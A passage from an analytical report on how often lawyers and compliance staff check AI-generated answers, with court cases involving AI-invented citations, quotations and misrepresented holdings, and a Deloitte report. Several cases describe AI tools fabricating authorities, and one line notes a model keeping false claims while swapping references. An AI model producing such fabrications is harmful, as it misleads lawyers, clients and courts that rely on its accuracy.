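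The caution is explained by their experience, as more than half found the output unreliable or unhelpful. One asked about ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The answer cited a real case in which a mistrial had occurred, but the decision concerned a later trial and did not discuss the question. A specialist would notice this on reading the opinion, but someone who saw only the case name and the word "mistrial" would not.

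These statements are mostly about how lawyers ought to work. Ten of the 17 interviewees had never used AI professionally, so they could not describe how they check its output at work. The researchers also had trouble recruiting. The people who agreed to an hour's interview about AI, including six law professors, probably think about its risks more than most.

### Comparing the accounts with the logs

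| Study | People | Evidence | What counted as checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Mouse logs | Clicking on a reference | About 12% on the most-used system |
| Biswas and Lin | Users in public collections of conversations | Transcripts | Asking the chatbot for support, or disputing its answer | 28.7% of replies |
| Owens and colleagues | 153 Reddit posters with legal problems | Their own posts | Comparing models, reading legal sources or asking a professional | 17.3% of posts |
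| John and colleagues | 380 law students | Survey | Looking up AI citations in a law database | 52.6% "sometimes" |
| *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* | 17 public defence professionals | Interviews | Human verification of any kind | All called it necessary |

When researchers ask directly, people report more checking than they mention unprompted or than logs show. Exaggeration may explain part of the gap, since few law students or lawyers want to admit that they don't check. The gap is also smaller than it looks, because a student who checks one answer in five can honestly say they check "sometimes".

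Click logs can also miss checking, because people may search elsewhere instead of following the chatbot's links, as they did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A lawyer might paste a case name into Westlaw, for example. But people may open a source without reading it, and asking the same chatbot again is a weak check. None of these studies compared what people said about their checking with what the same people did, so we don't know how much they exaggerate, if at all.

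None of the studies described here measured how often compliance officers, auditors or bank staff open the sources an assistant cites, or how often they adopt its wrong answers. Compliance specialists appear only in the benchmark studies, where they judged the tests and had time set aside to do so.

The law students in the trial are probably the closest comparison to compliance staff, because they produced graded written work from legal sources. But they had no backlog of other questions and no customers waiting for a letter. A company that runs its own assistant could fill part of this gap in the evidence by logging how often staff open the cited article and whether they do so more often when a mistake would have serious consequences.

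### Whether careful review can do what the rules ask

Lawyers must check AI output even if no one knows how well they do it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and should verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. It allows less checking if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Under New York's model rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, signing a court paper certifies that the signer reviewed it.

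Williams argues that lawyers cannot meet these duties properly because they lack the necessary evidence. To decide how much to check, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. He says existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at one point in time. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Institutions rely instead on training, checklists and written policies. In one Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm had a policy requiring independent verification.

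Williams is largely right about how often tools fail. The published tests of Westlaw and Lexis cover old versions or a single area of law, so a lawyer who uses a current version for another task has no published failure rate to rely on. A compliance officer is usually worse off, since nobody outside the company has tested the assistant on the company's policies.

There is more evidence on the other two questions than his account allows, though little of it concerns lawyers. Vals AI's scoring separates minor slips from wrong conclusions, which gives a rough measure of severity. Tests of automatic checkers show which citation errors software finds easily and which it misses. The best figures on human reviewers come from the dermatologists who used CORA, who seldom gave up a correct answer unless a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. Careful review therefore seems to depend heavily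 on whether the error is visible in the source.

The student trial, which Williams's review of the research omits, comes closest to measuring what a supervising lawyer wants to know, because it counted errors in finished work after a person had used the tool. It found three hallucinations in about 254 assignments done with Vincent, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 35 per thousand. The count excludes missing authorities and exceptions, which Williams thinks reviewers cannot find without redoing the research.

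He also describes a trap in the duty itself, because the more carefully a lawyer checks, the less time the tool saves. The trial offers some reassurance. Students saved 14% to 37% of their time with Vincent on most assignments, and their reported times should include any checking they did, though how much they did is unknown. If an assignment took 100 minutes without AI and a student using Vincent had opened no sources, checking them at three minutes each would erase the saving after about five to twelve sources.

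Part of Williams's argument is too pessimistic for compliance. He contrasts generative AI with software that sorts documents by relevance in lawsuits, which courts have accepted for more than a decade because lawyers can review a sample and calculate an error rate. He says each generated document is unique, so a judgment about one does not generalise to others. That fairly describes legal briefs, but an assistant that answers questions about a fixed set of policies will get many of the same questions repeatedly. A department can therefore test it on a sample of them, in the way described earlier, and get an error rate that applies to the others too.

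The bank can measure its reviewers in a similar way. Suppose ten employees each receive 20 cited answers in a training session, five of them wrong, and can use their normal sources. That gives 50 chances to catch an error. Some of the wrong answers could cite the wrong article, and others could leave out an exception. Williams objects that local tests like this are small, differ between organisations and are never shared. Those are good reasons not to apply one bank's results to another, but the bank that ran the test would still learn which errors its own staff miss.

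## Court filings and reports with false citations

When a court brief contains a false citation, the judge can order the lawyer to explain in writing where it came from and who checked it. Court orders therefore show in detail how false citations get past several people, but only in cases where someone eventually caught them.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief in New York that relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT, which had no legal database to search. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about false AI-generated material, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in that lawsuit.

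### Invented cases

In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned lawyers in a patent suit over citations that ChatGPT had made up. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reported that the lawyer who took responsibility had to pay $5,000, lost his admission to that court and had to report himself to disciplinary authorities. Two lawyers at another firm had to pay $3,000 each. According to FindLaw, five lawyers were involved, and each seems to have relied on another to check the citations. The judge also refused to let them file a corrected brief, which may have hurt their client more than the fines did.

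A month earlier, a judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had dealt with a similar lapse. A New York lawyer drafted a filing with AI, her local co-counsel signed it without checking, and the judge's staff found the errors. Each extra signature makes a brief look better checked, but the signer may have just assumed that someone else had opened the sources.

Tools that search real law have not ended the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed Charlotin's database. Charlotin also lists a California case from the same month in which a lawyer using Lexis+ with Protégé cited three invented cases and had to pay $2,500. The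 entry does not record whether those citations had links, so it doesn't quite refute LexisNexis's promise about *linked* citations. But a missing link is a warning only until the lawyer copies the text into a brief, where most citations have no links.

Some people may use AI without choosing to. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case in the High Court, and that the reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report, adds that two judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory". An employee who types a question about data breaches into a search engine may get the same kind of AI response.

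### Invented quotations that the other side missed

*Noland v. Land of the Free* was a California appeal in an employment dispute. The plaintiff's lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve the prose, and ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors. He didn't read the final text before filing it. By the usual count, 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were false. Most of the cases he cited were real, but some were irrelevant to the point and a few did not exist. He hadn't asked ChatGPT for legal research, so he had little reason to expect new legal material in the text.

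The court noticed the fabricated citations itself. In September 2025 it fined the lawyer $10,000. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees. According to ABA Journal, the judges pointed out that the opposing lawyers "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and apparently learned of them only from the court's order.

Two months later, a Minnesota court dealt with a similar lapse in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025). The plaintiff's lawyer had not checked the citations in the defendant's brief because he thought he already had the winning argument. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi fee dispute described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

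Opposing lawyers have more reason to check a citation than almost any other reader, since exposing a false one damages their opponent, and they often catch false citations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an emergency motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell whose errors came to light because the opposing firm reported them. But if opposing lawyers sometimes don't check, a colleague who receives a compliance answer with a plausible article number probably won't either.

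### Real cases that do not support the point

After losing a trial in Chicago, lawyers for the city's housing authority filed a motion citing a nonexistent case. Their lead lawyer argued that this was the only false citation. The plaintiffs' lawyers then read the motion's other sources and found fourteen places where a cited case did not support the point it was cited for. According to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the judge called these "examples of non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings" rather than differences of nuance. Two earlier filings in the same case also contained false material. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports penalties of $10,000 for one lawyer and $49,500 for the firm.

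The invented case seems to have led to the discovery of the other errors, which came out only when someone with a strong motive read the decisions. If the motion had cited only real cases, the misstatements might well have gone unnoticed.

A model can make this kind of error even when it is given the right document. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer $5,000 because his brief in a murder appeal contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A compliance assistant that works from a company's own handbook can fail in the same way.

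### A correction that removed the quotation marks

The clearest example of a wrong citation that looks right comes from a case about the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes. The judge, Lori Will, described what happened in an order of 1 July 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

The plaintiffs filed their brief on 22 January. Five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. In the corrected brief, he had deleted the quotation marks around the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

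For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who run a company nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it is about using corporate money for personal benefit, and Will found that the idea appears nowhere in it. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". The remaining cases may all have been real, but *Perconti* did not support the argument. After the correction, an exact quotation search could no longer find the error.

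Will's final decision came on 13 November. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, which his firm was testing, to draft and condense arguments. Perplexity normally puts links to web pages beside its answers, but neither Brinsa's account nor the July order establishes whether the lawyer saw any links for these passages. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not look at the authorities himself.

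The firm had required experienced lawyers to review AI output since July 2025 and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired its AI subcommittee. Because of these safeguards, Will penalized only the lawyer, ordering him to pay $2,500. She did not require him to take an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped to train others. His clients still won the fee dispute.

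Other lawyers have "corrected" filings in much the same way. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court found that deleting invented cases but keeping the statements of law was a cover-up, not a correction. Vaquill puts the penalties and fees in that case at $110,204.38, the largest figure for a US lawyer in Charlotin's database. The language model that revised the Chinese legal reports seems to have handled false citations in much the same way.

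### The Deloitte report and other official documents

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book supposedly written by a colleague. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report also cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

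Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to refund its final instalment. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through the department's cloud account. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

Rudge noticed that several real references had replaced some of the invented ones. He inferred that the original claims had never rested on a particular source. That is plausible, and it resembles post-rationalization, except that people chose the sources. Much of the work was a review of software and business rules, so the main findings may well have been sound without any of the references. In that case, the references were there to make the report look better researched, which they did until a reader who knew the field noticed one that could not be right.

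Some decision-makers have relied on false authorities. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it rested on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin attributes two invented and two misrepresented cases in that matter to the prosecutor and the judge. In India, opponents of an insolvency order say that most of the Supreme Court judgments it cites cannot be verified, but that allegation is unresolved.

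No public case appears to show a regulator or a company acting on a wrongly cited answer from a compliance assistant. The nearest case is probably one involving Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after buying his ticket, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. When the airline refused the refund, he took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that he could have read the linked page. In 2024 the tribunal ruled for the customer, finding that he had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. The chat took place just before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of system, but the ruling suggests that linking to the correct policy may not excuse a company's wrong answer.

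The lack of reported compliance cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. A court brief is read by an opponent and a judge and goes on the public record, but nobody argues the other side of an internal answer about Article 33. Customers who receive an unnecessary letter about a stolen laptop have no reason to look up the exception for encrypted data, and a regulator investigating a late warning will see the delay but not necessarily the answer that caused it. A company that finds the mistake itself can correct it without making it public.

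### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had listed 2,184 decisions by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The database includes warnings and orders to explain as well as sanctions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000 on 17 November.

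Charlotin sorts the false material by type. The 50 newest entries in a copy from May 2026, dated between 22 April and 6 May, divide as follows:

| What the entry records | Entries |
|---|---|
| Invented material only | 27 |
| Invented material along with false quotations or misrepresented sources | 15 |
| False quotations or misrepresented sources only | 6 |
| No type given | 2 |

Of the 50 entries, 42 contain invented material, nearly always a case, 15 contain misrepresented sources, and 13 contain both. The overlap may simply mean that AI systems that invent cases also distort real ones, but the Chicago motion suggests another explanation, that finding an invented case often leads people to read the other cases cited.

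These proportions differ sharply from those in the Stanford tests of legal research tools, where most of the published errors cited real sources, partly because many of the filings came from general chatbots. Much of the remaining difference is probably because invented cases are easier to catch than misdescribed ones. Suppose that 1,000 briefs cite an invented case and another 1,000 only misdescribe real ones. If half of the first group and one in twenty of the second are caught, the database will show 500 against 50, even though the two errors are equally common.

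Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries for lawyers. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool, so we can't tell from these figures which is safer.

For the same reason, the database cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more careless. Vaquill's counts for US lawyers rise from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, concluded in February that the problem "is getting worse—not better", and Rodriguez (2026) argues that inconsistent sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. The number of filings with false citations has almost certainly grown, but the share of AI-assisted filings that contain them could have fallen, because far more lawyers now use AI. Courts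 and opponents also look harder than they did in 2023. If more lawyers take Barago's advice and check their opponents' citations, the count will rise even if briefs improve.
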